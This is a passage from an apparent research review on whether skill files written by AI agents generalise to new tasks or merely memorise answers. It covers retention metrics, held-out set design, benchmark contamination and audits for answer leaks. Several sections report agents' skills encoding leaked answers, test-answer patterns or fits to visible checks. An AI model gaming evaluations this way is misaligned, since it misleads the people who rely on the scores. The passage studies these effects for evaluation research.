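The 12.4-point gain alone could have come from copied answers. The 8.3-point gain on the variants makes that unlikely as the main explanation, because a copied destination would be wrong in the changed flight task. Three other models, each using skills it had written itself, also improved on the variants, by 3.9 to 8.6 points.

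The results for GPT-5.5 are less favourable on a stricter measure, the share of tasks fully completed. The skills raised this share by 25.0 percentage points on the demonstrated tasks and by 9.4 on the variants. Much of this difference comes from the runs without a skill, in which GPT-5.5 completed 23.4% of the demonstrated tasks and 37.5% of the variants. With the skills, it completed almost the same share of both, 48.4% and 46.9%.

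The untested cell matters if someone wants to give GPT-5.5's skills to a smaller model for new work. Success in the other three cells makes a benefit plausible, but the smaller model might handle only the demonstrated details well.

### How new are the new tasks?

A held-out task may be nearly identical to a learning task, or it may belong to a different job. If a skill contains domain knowledge, the results to expect on the held-out task depend on how the two tasks differ.

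| What changes | Invoice example | What a claim of domain knowledge predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent checks the same invoices again | A lift, but an answer key predicts one too |
| The instance | It checks next month's invoices | A lift that does not depend on remembered amounts or layouts |
| The type of task | It forecasts the company's cash flow | A lift only where both jobs use the same facts or steps |
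| The role or setting | It works for an auditor, or for another company | A lift from content that does not depend on the first user's purpose, tools or conventions |

Even within one type of task, what counts as a new instance can vary. In the benchmarks that Piao and colleagues used, it can be another spreadsheet, a bug in another code repository, or a health question from another medical specialty. A good result on the health questions supports a broader claim than one on the spreadsheets, because another specialty may require different medical facts, while another spreadsheet may have the same layout as one in a learning task.

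New instances can also be harder than the learning tasks. *SkillCraft* (2026) had agents save skills while solving easy tasks and then use them on hard ones, and also tried the reverse. The agents could not change the skills in between. The transferred skills typically ran successfully 97% to 100% of the time, which shows that the stored code still worked but not that it contributed what the harder tasks needed.

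Failure on a new type of task is usually weak evidence of memorisation. A skill on estimating floods is unlikely to help an agent fix a software bug, however much hydrology it contains. Such a failure counts against the skill only if someone has claimed that it teaches something broader, such as how to check one's own work.

A skill may not transfer between roles even when the file type stays the same. The PDF skills in AFTER helped in the role they were developed for but hurt performance in another. To test this kind of transfer, Belikova and colleagues can withhold an entire role, for example by developing a PDF skill on three roles' tasks and testing it on a fourth's. A skill that fails this test may still contain knowledge about its original role. A skill developed for project managers could then be accurately described as containing knowledge of their PDF work, but not of PDFs in general.

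### What repeating the same task can show

In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) study whether agents can learn from their own runs. In one condition, an agent first attempts a task without a skill. It then writes a skill using a file that contains the task, the grading criteria, its grade, and summaries of its output and trajectory. The same agent then attempts the same task in a fresh run, with the same input files and the skill.

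The results on 101 tasks were mixed. In nanobot, one of the two harnesses, MiniMax-M2.7 improved from 91.0% to 94.5%, while Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 56.5% to 54.3%. Each task ran once per condition, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Peng and colleagues call what they measure "within-task skill distillation" and warn that their results are not evidence that the skills generalise to new tasks, users or domains. The design can show whether an agent can turn the record of one attempt into a document that helps it repeat the job, and whether that document helps enough to be worth writing. This is useful to know if the job recurs with the same files.

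The design cannot show why a skill helped. MiniMax's skills may have contained better procedures, or just details of the files and the grading. Peng and colleagues made simple copying harder by including conflicting records and outdated revisions that the agent has to reconcile. But the correct way to reconcile them is the same in the second run, so a skill could record that too.

When a skill is tested on the task it came from, failure to improve can be more informative than success, because if the skill doesn't help on that task, we have little reason to expect it to help elsewhere. This applies only if the agent wrote a skill. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8% to 1.0% in nanobot, but it wrote no skills in this condition, so we can't infer from the drop what its skills would have contained.

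### Memorisation in the model's weights

An agent's underlying model can also memorise a test task that was in its training data. Researchers call this benchmark contamination. The memorised material is in the model's weights, so deleting the skill doesn't remove it.

Contamination is common. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software bugs from public code repositories. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original bug fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on problems in their training data, because they had learned details that the tests required but the task description left out.

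The problem also affects base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Giving no credit for those questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. Experiments that deliberately add test questions to training data confirm the causal link. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several such experiments and concludes that models memorise and use the test data.

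Comparing an agent with and without a skill removes part of this problem. Let W be the percentage of tasks that the agent passes by working them out, and R the percentage that it passes only because it remembers the answer. Then:

lift = (W with skill − W without skill) + (R with skill − R without skill)

If the agent remembers the same answers in both conditions, R inflates both scores equally and cancels out of the lift. If the skill changes R, the lift is wrong. In this invented example with 40 tasks, the skill always teaches the agent to work out six more, so its real contribution is 15 percentage points.

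| Condition | Worked out | Only remembered | Total passed | Lift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 12 | 8 | 20 | – |
| Skill leaves R unchanged | 18 | 8 | 26 | +15.0 |
| Skill prompts three more memories | 18 | 11 | 29 | +22.5 |
| Skill teaches two tasks the agent already remembered | 18 | 6 | 24 | +10.0 |

A skill that names the library where a well-known bug occurred might prompt the agent to recall the fix. The lift then includes tasks that the agent recalled rather than worked out. Contamination can also make a useful skill look weaker, because the skill gets no credit for teaching a task that the agent already passes from memory. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their paired comparisons cannot eliminate every effect of memorisation.

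The comparison misses another route, in which the model that writes the skill remembers a benchmark answer from training and puts it in the file. This can happen even if the experimenter never showed it that task. The recipient may not remember the answer, so its score without the skill would not reveal the leak. The task would still count as held-out because nobody used it to develop the skill, and the leaked answer would raise the bottom row of the two-by-two table as well.

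A skill can contain memorised test tasks even when the learning and test tasks are kept apart, because the model that wrote it may have been trained on the test tasks. Piao and colleagues tested their software skills on bugs from SWE-bench Verified, using different repositories for learning and testing. That split keeps the test bugs out of the learning tasks, but it doesn't change what the model was trained on earlier. Ruling out this source of memorisation requires test tasks that could not have been in the model's training data, such as ones created after its training ended.

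## How much of the gain survives on tasks the skill was not learned from?

In the most direct comparison so far, about half of the gain survived on average. Piao and colleagues tested six ways of producing a skill on six benchmarks, and 21 of the 36 resulting skills raised the agent's score on the tasks they were learned from. Those 21 raised scores by an average of 8.4 percentage points on the learning tasks and 4.5 on new tasks of the same kind. Some kept their whole gain on the new tasks, while others lowered the agent's score. Studies with other models and other kinds of work found similarly uneven results, so a large gain on the learning tasks doesn't reliably predict the gain on new ones.

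### Measuring what carries over

An agent often scores lower on new tasks than on the tasks its skill came from. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with the skill, because the new tasks may simply be harder. Piao and colleagues allow for this by computing lift separately on each set of tasks and taking the difference:

retention = lift on the held-out tasks − lift on the learning tasks

Here is an invented example:

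| Tasks | No skill (%) | With the skill (%) | Lift (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Held-out | 35 | 45 | +10 |

With the skill, the score falls by 25 points between the two sets, from 70% to 45%. But the agent without a skill also loses 15 points, so the held-out tasks are harder. Retention is 10 − 20 = −10 points, and that is the part of the drop that concerns the skill. (The retention ratio in *SKILLADAM* is a different measure, which compares the scores of two agents.)

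Someone deciding which skills to install needs the held-out lift, because retention only shows how far the learning score overstated that lift. A skill that changes nothing has a retention of zero, while the skill in the example has a retention of −10 and still adds 10 points on new work.

### Six methods on six benchmarks

Piao and colleagues used one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, for every step of every method. In the simplest method, the model wrote a skill once and never changed it. SkillGen compares successful and failed attempts, and Trace2Skill merges lessons from many trajectories. SkillOpt makes limited edits to a single document, while EvoSkill builds up a folder of skills. GEPA, originally a prompt optimiser, keeps several candidate texts and revises them based on the agent's runs. Each method selected its final skill using validation tasks before the held-out test.

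The benchmarks cover spreadsheets, software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), clinicians' health questions (HealthBench), scientific visualisations (SciVisAgentBench) and programs in the statistical language R (RBioBench Clinical and RBioBench Omics). The two RBioBench benchmarks share one set of learning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the learning lift, then the held-out lift, in percentage points.

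| Method | Spreadsheets | SWE-bench | HealthBench | RBioBench Clinical | RBioBench Omics | SciVisAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written once | +10.0 / +5.0 | +7.5 / +2.5 | +4.3 / +4.7 | 0.0 / +5.9 | 0.0 / −4.4 | −0.8 / −0.7 |
| SkillGen | +12.5 / +5.0 | +7.5 / +5.0 | +6.8 / +6.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / −4.4 | 0.0 / +3.1 |
| Trace2Skill | +12.5 / +10.0 | +2.5 / −2.5 | +5.6 / +5.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | −0.2 / −3.5 |
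| SkillOpt | +25.0 / +12.5 | +10.0 / +7.5 | +10.0 / +8.0 | −27.5 / 0.0 | −27.5 / −13.1 | −1.3 / +1.4 |
| EvoSkill | +17.5 / +2.5 | +10.0 / +5.0 | +9.3 / +8.5 | +2.5 / +5.9 | +2.5 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −2.1 |
| GEPA | +5.0 / −7.5 | +7.5 / +2.5 | +7.1 / +6.2 | −2.5 / −5.9 | −2.5 / −13.1 | +0.4 / +0.6 |

Of the 21 skills that improved on their learning tasks, five kept the whole gain, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Retention ranged from +3.4 points, for EvoSkill on RBioBench Clinical, to −15.0, for EvoSkill on spreadsheets. Most of the held-out sets have 40 tasks or fewer, so a single task can move a skill from one category to another. Some of the 21 skills were also included because they were lucky on their learning tasks, and their gain would shrink on new tasks even if they contained no memorised details.

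The share of its gain that a skill keeps on held-out tasks doesn't show which skill helps most on those tasks. SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill lost half of its 25-point gain, but the remaining 12.5 points were still the largest held-out gain of the six skills. Trace2Skill's skill kept most of a smaller gain and had the second-largest held-out gain.

Ten of the 36 skills left the agent worse off on held-out tasks than no skill at all. Eight of those ten had not helped on their learning tasks either, so overfitting (fitting the learning tasks so closely that performance on others suffers) is not the main explanation. A user who discarded every skill that failed to help on its learning tasks would have kept only two of the ten. SkillOpt's RBioBench skill is the clearest case. The agent scored 25% on the validation tasks with it and 45% without a skill, so that comparison would have been enough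 to reject it.

How much of the gain survived depended more on the type of work than on the method. Averaged over the six methods, the gain fell from 13.8 points to 4.6 on held-out spreadsheet tasks and from 7.5 to 3.3 on held-out software bugs, but only from 7.2 to 6.7 on HealthBench. This may seem surprising, because the HealthBench test questions came from medical specialties that were absent from the learning tasks, while the new spreadsheets required the same types of operation as the old ones. Perhaps the HealthBench skills mostly improved how the agent searched the literature and used its sources, which would help in any specialty. Piao and colleagues do not test this, and they consider six benchmarks too few to tell whether the distance between learning and test tasks explains the results.

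When the researchers read the skills that carried over badly, they found details of individual tasks written as general rules. One skill prescribed particular column names and an output file, another applied a checklist to every task without stating when it was relevant, and a third required a summary file from every run. That last rule came from the summary-file edit described earlier, which was a sensible repair for a task the agent had failed for lack of a summary file. It did harm because the editor stated it far more broadly than the evidence allowed. These are examples, and the researchers did not count how often the pattern occurs. General rules could also help, as the checks on required files and table sizes did in the same run.

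### Writing a new skill for each task

Piao and colleagues argue that any method that edits a permanent skill after each failure is prone to this problem. Their alternative, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), keeps only a guide on how to write skills. Its six parts cover reading the task, choosing tools and sources, writing the procedure, checking the result, finding the cause of a failure and repairing the output. For each new task, the model reads the guide along with the task's instructions, files and documentation, writes a skill for that task alone, and discards it afterwards. A skill can therefore name a column in one workbook without affecting work on the next.

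Learning changes only the guide. After a failed task, the model finds the first step that went wrong and rewrites the one part of the guide that should have prevented it. It keeps the edit only if

tasks fixed − 2 × tasks broken > 0

on the validation tasks. An edit that fixes five tasks and breaks two passes, since 5 − 4 = 1, while one that fixes four and breaks two does not.

GSO had the highest held-out score on all six benchmarks. Its lead over the best existing method ranged from 4.3 points on HealthBench to 22.5 on software bugs, where it scored 47.5% against SkillOpt's 25.0%.

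These are large differences, but GSO also gave the agent more help during the test. For every task, it made an extra model call to write a skill from that task's own files. The agent could then check its output and retry once, which it could not do with the other methods. As Piao and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison shows that GSO works as a whole, but not which part is responsible.

The scores give another reason to suspect the extra help. On five of the six benchmarks, GSO's lift was 12 to 20 points larger on held-out tasks than on learning tasks. On SciVisAgentBench, it scored 5.0 points below the no-skill baseline on the learning tasks and 11.7 points above it on the held-out tasks. A guide revised in response to one set of tasks should fit that set at least as well as a new one, so learning alone is unlikely to produce this pattern. One possible explanation is that the agent got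 its retry only on the held-out tasks. Two more runs would help, one with the original human-written guide before any learning and one in which agents using ordinary skills also get a retry.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for methods that revise the harness. It gives all methods the same budget and includes two that learn nothing lasting: running the agent several times and letting it revise its attempt. According to a summary in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026), revising the harness on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained little on held-out tasks and did no better than running the agent more often. GSO has not been tested this way.

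### Two matched halves of one benchmark

*NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has 56 tasks in a specialised field, the analysis of brain scans, using seven families of scientific software. The study divided the tasks into two halves of 28, matched by the complexity of the analysis, the type of scan and the software. Agents attempted the learning half without step-by-step instructions, and a model turned their trajectories into skill libraries. The model never saw the reference answers, and was told only that a failed attempt's output did not meet the requirements. A separate check screened the libraries for leaked answers.

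Five models each went through up to three rounds of learning. For each model, the researchers selected the version of the library with the highest score on the learning half and reported its score on the other half. The starting point was a minimal library that told agents where to find the software, so the gains below are relative to that library and not to an agent without skills. (The scores include partial credit.)

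All five models improved on the learning half, by 7.1 to 25.0 percentage points. On the held-out half, the changes ranged from −2.4 to +13.1 points. GPT-5.6-sol had the largest learning gain, from 72.6% to 97.6%, but was the only model whose held-out score fell, from 82.1% to 79.8%. Qwen3.6-35B gained 19.6 points on the learning half and 3.0 on the held-out half, and GLM-4.7-flash gained 16.1 and 1.2. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss had the largest held-out gains, at 13.1 and 11.7 points.

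By the third round of learning, the held-out gain had shrunk to 9.5 points for Opus 4.8 and to about 1 point for gpt-oss. The expert-written library also did better than gpt-oss's own on the held-out half, 40.5% against 34.5%. Each condition ran only once and one task is worth up to 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The difference between the halves is much clearer, since every model improved on the half the skills were learned from and three of the five barely changed on the held-out half.

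### Libraries that help another model more than their author

Zhong and colleagues also had models swap libraries and tested them on the held-out half of the tasks. This is one of the few experiments to change both the agent and the tasks. In four of six pairings, the recipient did better with another model's library than with its own. The table shows the scores for two of the recipients, with the first column derived from the gains reported above.

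| Recipient | Starting library (%) | Own library (%) | Claude Opus 4.8's library (%) | GPT-5.6-sol's library (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | 35.1 | 36.3 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 54.8 | 47.6 |

GLM-4.7-flash gained about 1 point on new tasks from its own experience and about 10 points from the experience of either of the other two models. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that an agent can follow a good procedure it would not have found itself.

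A skill library may contain domain knowledge that helps a weaker model even if it does not improve its author's score on held-out tasks. The most informative case is GPT-5.6-sol's library, which raised its author's score by 25.0 points on the learning tasks but slightly lowered it on the held-out ones. Those scores alone would strongly suggest memorisation, but the library also raised GLM's score on the same held-out tasks by 10.1 points, which remembered details of other tasks could hardly do. GPT-5.6-sol probably did not benefit because it already knew most of the general content, since it started at 82.1% on the held-out tasks. However, with 28 tasks and a single run, GLM's gain amounts to only about three tasks.

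### Shared capabilities without shared solutions

A skill can also fail on held-out tasks because the learning tasks contained nothing relevant to them. If an agent practises on invoices and its skill doesn't help with cash-flow forecasts, the method may have missed a useful lesson, or the invoices may have contained no lesson about forecasting. Tan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *EngramBench*, point out that you can't tell which from the score alone. Conversely, when the learning and test tasks are very similar, such as tasks from the same code repository, the agent may succeed by copying earlier code.

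Their benchmark has 30 learning tasks and 13 transfer tasks. In each task, an agent spends several hours building a business software system while a simulated user asks questions and rejects incomplete work. The benchmark follows the rule "capability overlap without solution overlap", which means that the learning and transfer tasks raise some of the same engineering problems but share no code or business rules.

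For every transfer task, Tan and colleagues identify the learning episodes in which an agent met a relevant problem. In one episode, an agent building a billing system added a correction to an account, found that the correction was missing when it read the account back, and repaired the query. The transfer task MeterSettle, a system for metered charges, also has to add corrections without overwriting old records. An agent cannot copy the earlier query, but it can remember to check that corrections appear. The mapping shows that the history contained a relevant lesson, but not whether a skill captured it or an agent used it.

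The experiments cover four of the 13 transfer tasks, with three GPT-5.5 runs per task in each condition. The main set of 20 skills came from the full history of the learning tasks. With these skills, the share of hidden checks that the software passed rose from 46.6% to 51.3%, a gain of 4.6 points. Average coding time fell 55%, from 189 to 84 minutes.

Most of the gain in correctness came from one task. The published percentages correspond to 519 checks over the 12 runs, of which the agents passed 242 without skills and 266 with them. EscrowGuard, a system for holding and releasing payments, accounts for 20 of the 24 additional passes, and its score rose from 18.5% without skills to 33.3% with them. Across the other three tasks, the gain was only about 1 percentage point. CapacityLease, which allocates limited computing capacity, got slightly worse, even though the learning history included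 a particularly similar episode, in which an agent found that its program recovered only 572 of 2,000 expired reservations and fixed it to recover all of them.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the skills work by transferring abstract engineering capabilities. They tested this with two further sets of skills.

| Skills | Checks passed, of 519 | Share passed (%) | Average coding time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
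| None | 242 | 46.6 | 189.0 |
| 20 from the full history | 266 | 51.3 | 84.5 |
| 20 from the reduced history | 273 | 52.6 | 91.7 |
| 3 of the original 20 | 251 | 48.4 | At least 190.9 |

The researchers produced the reduced history by removing about 70% of the text, targeting the important records of implementation, debugging and checking. The resulting skills did slightly better than the originals. The researchers take this to mean that the quality of the lessons matters more than the volume of history. That may be right, but the result also weakens the evidence that the skills came from the recorded experience. The remaining text may still have contained the lessons, or the model that wrote the skills may have supplied much of the advice from its own general knowledge of software engineering. Testing a set of 20 skills written by that model with no history would help to decide between these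 explanations.

The set of three skills leaves out the main engineering procedures and keeps only basic advice on interfaces. It lost most of the lift and all of the time saving, as expected if those procedures mattered. But it also has 17 fewer skills, so both the number of skills and their content changed. A fairer comparison would replace the missing procedures with 17 skills on other subjects.

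The time saving is the better-supported result. It appeared with both sets of 20 skills, and Tan and colleagues attribute only about six minutes of it to shorter waits for outside services. Agents with the full set also made fewer, larger edits and issued about a quarter fewer commands. The skills may have spared the agent much trial and error without greatly improving the finished software. It remains uncertain whether they did so because of what earlier agents had learned.

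### Increasing the distance in steps

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses new tasks that differ from the learning tasks in known ways. It has 30 families of six tasks, and each family shares an underlying procedure. Agents learn from three tasks in each family. Of the other three, one places the procedure inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut that passes only superficial checks, and one combines the procedure with other skills. The agents attempted these new tasks with their skills frozen, and also repeated the learning tasks.

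In the main condition with self-written skills, agents wrote a skill after their first attempt at a task family and revised it after later failures. Averaged over ten combinations of model and harness, these skills raised success on the repeated learning tasks by 4.0 points over no skill, but lowered it on the held-out tasks by 2.6, with eight of the ten combinations scoring lower. With Claude Opus 4.6, the learning score rose by 10.0 points while the held-out score fell by 5.6, and the largest loss came on tasks that combined several skills. When agents updated their skills after every attempt, successful or not, the average held-out effect was close to zero.

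Lei and colleagues included a control that helps with the ambiguity *EngramBench* addresses. Instead of a skill, they gave the agent condensed records of its earlier attempts at tasks in the same family, which raised the average held-out score from 34.7% to 37.6%. The history therefore contained something useful for the new tasks, and turning it into a skill lost some of it. Without this control, one might have concluded that the learning tasks contained nothing useful for the new ones.

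Another experiment kept the type of task the same and changed only the files. In *SkillEvoReg*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let SkillOpt revise a spreadsheet skill through eight passes over 80 learning tasks. They tested it on two held-out sets of 40 tasks with similar instructions and the same mix of operations. The workbooks in one set resembled those in the learning tasks, while the other set had more workbooks with several sheets, merged cells or formulas that refer to other sheets. Each score is the average of three test runs.

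| Version of the skill | Familiar workbooks (%) | Different workbooks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| After one pass | 63.3 | 35.8 |
| After four passes | 54.2 | 46.7 |
| After eight passes | 61.7 | 37.5 |

In the first four passes, the agent learned a great deal that applied to unfamiliar workbooks. Over the last four, its score rose by 7.5 points on familiar workbooks but fell by 9.2 on unfamiliar ones. The score on familiar workbooks was highest after the first pass, though, and fell to 50.0% after the fifth. Someone choosing a version by that score alone would have taken the one after the first pass, which scored 10.8 points below the best version on unfamiliar workbooks. By the end, the skill was almost 24 times its original length. This was a single learning run, so other runs may peak earlier or later, or not at all.

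The table also shows that a raw gap can wrongly suggest severe overfitting. After eight passes, the skill scored 24.2 points lower on the different workbooks than on the familiar ones, but the gap was 38.3 points before any learning. Over the whole run, the score rose by 25.0 points on the different workbooks and by only 10.8 on the familiar ones.

Skills can also help on tasks further from the ones they were learned on. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes a skill for persistent web searching, learned on the question set SealQA. Without any edits, it raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a separate benchmark, from 43.5% to 48.8% on 128 questions. The same method had the worst retention in the spreadsheet test by Piao and colleagues. A rule to keep searching before settling on an answer applies more widely than a rule about a particular spreadsheet column.

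*EconSkills* (2026) reports a similar gain on tasks closer to the ones the skills were learned from, for agents that look up economic data on websites. With the matching skill, success on 100 held-out variants rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. Across three runs per variant, 46 runs changed from failure to success and 21 from success to failure. The agents also needed fewer steps, about 16 instead of 20.

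### How to build a held-out set

The held-out tasks should require knowledge that the learning tasks could have taught, without letting the agent reuse answers or incidental details from those tasks. Changing names and numbers only partly prevents this reuse, because tasks from one source often share patterns unrelated to the subject.

Nie and colleagues found such a habit in a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. SkillOpt's edits repeatedly strengthened the agent's preference for the option stating that a stronger result can be proved. That option was correct for 92 of the 217 test questions, so the preference helped on questions the agent had never seen, even though it relied on a pattern in the test rather than on mathematics. A similar habit could explain part of the large LiveMath gains that Tang and colleagues measured on held-out questions. Testing the agent on questions by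 other writers, or on the same questions with the answer options rebalanced, would show how much of such a gain comes from better mathematics.

At the other extreme, if the practice and held-out tasks have nothing in common, a gain of zero is impossible to interpret. A mapping like the one in *EngramBench* guards against this if the researchers complete it before they see any scores. *Socratic Skill Learning* (2026) instead gives the agent one practice task and a public description of the whole task family, which states what stays the same and what may vary. For instance, an agent that learns to recover a damaged database is told that the encoding and the depth of the recovery can change. The held-out tasks vary these features, and a fresh session attempts each one with the frozen skill. The description makes explicit which changes the skill is supposed to handle, but it also gives the skill's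 author a hint about what to generalise.

Several held-out sets at different distances from the tasks the skill was learned from are more useful than one. In the spreadsheet experiment, a different version of the skill was best on each of the two sets, which neither set alone would have shown. Even carefully matched sets need separate starting scores, since GPT-5.6-sol began 9.5 points higher on one half of *NIBench* than on the other.

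The remaining danger is that choosing a skill by its held-out score tends to inflate that score. Zhou and colleagues, who studied three methods that revise skills automatically, measured how large this effect can be on the small sets such methods use to accept edits. They simulated what the methods would report if every candidate were identical to the skill it replaced. The real runs of SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had reported gains of 3 to 17 points on these sets. Identical candidates produced gains at least as large in 56% to 94% of the simulations, purely because the methods kept the best of several noisy scores.

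On separate test tasks, the 16 skills from all three methods scored on average only 0.1 points above the hand-written skill they started from, which was already good. When two of the methods started from a three-word skill instead, they made up for the poor start, raising GPT-6-Luna's test score on business workflows by 18 to 19 points, to about the level they reached from the hand-written skill.

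A simple precaution is to accept an edit only if it wins twice. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, requiring one win accepted 24% to 41% of the edits that changed nothing, while requiring two accepted 6% to 17%. The stricter rule also rejected some good edits, keeping 55% to 94% of those that really solved two more tasks. It makes choosing a skill more reliable, but the final score still has to come from tasks that were not used to choose the skill.

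The same applies to the researchers' own decisions. Tan and colleagues designed their set of three skills after seeing how the earlier sets had performed on the same four tasks, and they rightly call that comparison exploratory. Once results on a held-out set have influenced the next version of a skill, that version needs to be tested on new tasks.

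## Can answer leaks be found by inspecting the skill?

Inspection can find answers copied word for word into a skill, but it is much less reliable for finding hints and task-bound rules, which may read like ordinary advice. Researchers limit what a skill's author can see, search the finished text, test whether a model can answer from the skill alone, and have another model judge the skill. Each method catches some leaks that the others miss, but even together they can't show that a skill has no leaks.

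### Limiting what the author sees

The simplest precaution is to hide the answers from whoever writes the skill. Studies differ in how strictly they do this. In *Trace2Skill*, the model that analysed failures could compare an agent's output with the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues hid the reference outputs, expected values, numerical tolerances and grader's messages from the model that wrote their brain-scan skills. That model had to phrase any lesson from a failed run as something to check, not as a confirmed answer. Hiding the tolerances matters because a skill could otherwise reveal how inaccurate an answer can be and still pass.

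*Learning by Doing* needed such precautions more than most studies, because it tested agents on the same tasks the skills were learned from. It evaluates a commercial service from Zep, the company that published the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted the tasks, the service wrote skills from its successful attempts, and three weaker models then attempted the same tasks. The skills raised the weaker models' pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points on the three main benchmarks, and any answers in the skills would have contributed directly to those gains.

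No agent in the study saw the reference solutions or the database queries that check the results. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office administration tasks, Opus also had no access to the command line, local files or the web, so it could not look up solutions. The weaker models had only the benchmark's own tools, a tool for reading skills and one for ending the task.

The skill's author can learn correct answers from successful trajectories even when the reference answers are hidden. For example, if an agent reports an overcharge of £412.60 and passes, the author can read that figure in the trajectory and know it is correct. Hiding the reference answers mainly stops the author from learning answers that no agent found.

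Withholding feedback also makes skills harder to improve. In one *SKILLREVISE* task, an agent had to speed up an online shop, and the verifier reported that the checkout took 916 milliseconds against a limit of 800. This message identified the problem for the editing model, but it also revealed the limit. The published excerpt of the revised skill instructs agents to look up the project's timing thresholds and measure the slow step, without mentioning 800. Under the stricter rules of Zhong and colleagues, the editing model would have received only the information that the attempt had failed.

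### Searching the text for answers

Li and colleagues check skills before admitting a task to *SkillsBench*. Besides the answers and task-specific details mentioned earlier, they forbid task identifiers, values copied from the task's specification and references to particular tests. An AI agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code tools looks for such content in each submitted task's skills, and tasks that fail are rejected. If a submission passes this and the other automated checks, a maintainer reviews it for at least 30 minutes. The maintainer also looks for shortcuts outside the skill, such as answers that an agent could extract from the test files.

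A program can easily find a filename or an expected output in a skill, but it can't always tell whether a number is general guidance or a leaked answer. Some of the most helpful skills in *SkillsBench* contain scripts with default settings tuned for a type of analysis. It takes knowledge of the field to tell, for example, whether a default suits most river data or only the river in the test. Exact matching also fails if the skill's author rewords an answer, such as by writing "just over four hundred pounds" instead of £412.60.

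*Learning by Doing* describes a search of the finished EnterpriseOps-Gym skills for text from the hidden database queries, database IDs, and values that the hidden checks expect. The search found only the names of data fields, common words, and the name of one HR service that the agents' tools return anyway. This is good evidence that the 275 skills did not contain copied answers.

The service also filters skills as it writes them. A model replaces names and identifiers with placeholders, and scanners reject text that still contains personal names, identifiers, passwords or private web addresses. The filters are mainly meant to protect customers' data, but they also remove many answers.

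A rule tied to one task can pass all of these filters. In AppWorld, another of the benchmarks, agents write code to operate simulated apps, and each scenario has three variants. One scenario had a variant about items the user had liked and downloaded, and another about items the user had liked or downloaded. The difference between "and" and "or" involves no name or number that a scanner could find. The service kept only one of these rules, and in two of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, agents did worse on this scenario with skills than without.

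The AppWorld scores also leave it unclear what the skills contained. The skills cite the successful trajectories they came from, and on the 96 variants with a cited trajectory, agents gained 5.9 to 22.2 points. On 48 other variants of the same scenarios, the change was between −1.4 and +2.1 points, apart from one gain of 9.0. *Learning by Doing* argues that this difference suggests the gain came from the skills' content and not just from the longer prompt. But the same pattern would appear if the skills retained details from the cited variants.

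A possible harmless explanation is that the 48 variants started with less room to improve, since agents often passed more than 90% of AppWorld tasks without skills. Separate starting scores for the two groups would help to show whether this is right or the skills leaked answers, as would searching the AppWorld skills the way the researchers searched the EnterpriseOps-Gym skills. For AppWorld, they report only that no agent's code read the answers or the test data, which rules out cheating during a run but not leaks in the skills.

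### Tool names that the agent was meant to find

Text checks can't settle whether the skills leak answers in τ³-bench banking, the third main benchmark in *Learning by Doing*. In this benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a simulated bank. Some tools are missing from its tool list, so it has to find their names in the bank's knowledge base. Each name ends in a number that the agent can't guess, and the skills contain these names.

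Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the test is meant to measure. A tool's name is a fact about the bank's system, and a human colleague writing a guide would probably include it. But finding the name is part of the task, and the skill lets the agent skip that part.

According to the paper, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool names from that of the procedures. The skills raised pass rates by an average of 8.6 points, but by 17.0 points on the 40 tasks that Opus solved in all four attempts and only 0.6 on the 30 it never solved. This pattern fits both explanations, because Opus's successes could have supplied good procedures, the right tool names, or both.

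Two more runs would help to separate them. In one, the agent would get the skills with the tool names removed, and in the other, only a list of the tool names. If the list alone produced most of the gain, the skills would mainly be saving the agent a search.

### What a manual audit can establish

A person can recognise a reworded answer that an exact search would miss. For their manual audit, the *SKILLREVISE* researchers separated what the editing model may use while repairing a skill from what may remain in the finished text. The boundary differs between benchmarks:

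| Benchmark | Allowed in the finished text | Counts as a leak |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench and SkillLearnBench-Random | Instructions for finding or checking paths, data layouts and values | The same details written as fixed constants |
| SWE-Skills-Bench-Hard | A general method for repairing software | A recipe for patching one repository, or text from the benchmark's own skill |
| ALFWorld | Advice on keeping track of objects or recovering from invalid actions | A remembered room layout, object position or sequence of actions |

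The researchers read a sample of finished skills, records of revisions and general lessons, and found no direct answer leaks. They do not give the size of the sample, which determines how reassuring the result is. If they had read 30 randomly chosen skills, finding no leaks would still be compatible with leaks in almost 10% of all skills.

*SKILLREVISE* presents the audit as a qualitative safeguard and names two remaining risks. The audit can't prove that every discarded draft was free of leaks, and the verifier's feedback can still lead the editor to fit a skill to the visible checks. The second risk matters more for the reported scores, because a skill can fit those checks closely without containing an answer an auditor would recognise.

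The editor's prompts prohibited task answers, hidden values and one-off constants, but the records of failed attempts still mention over-specific or hard-coded repairs on nine tasks. The count is rough because the records come from the revision process itself and many entries have no failure type.

### Testing whether a skill gives away the answer

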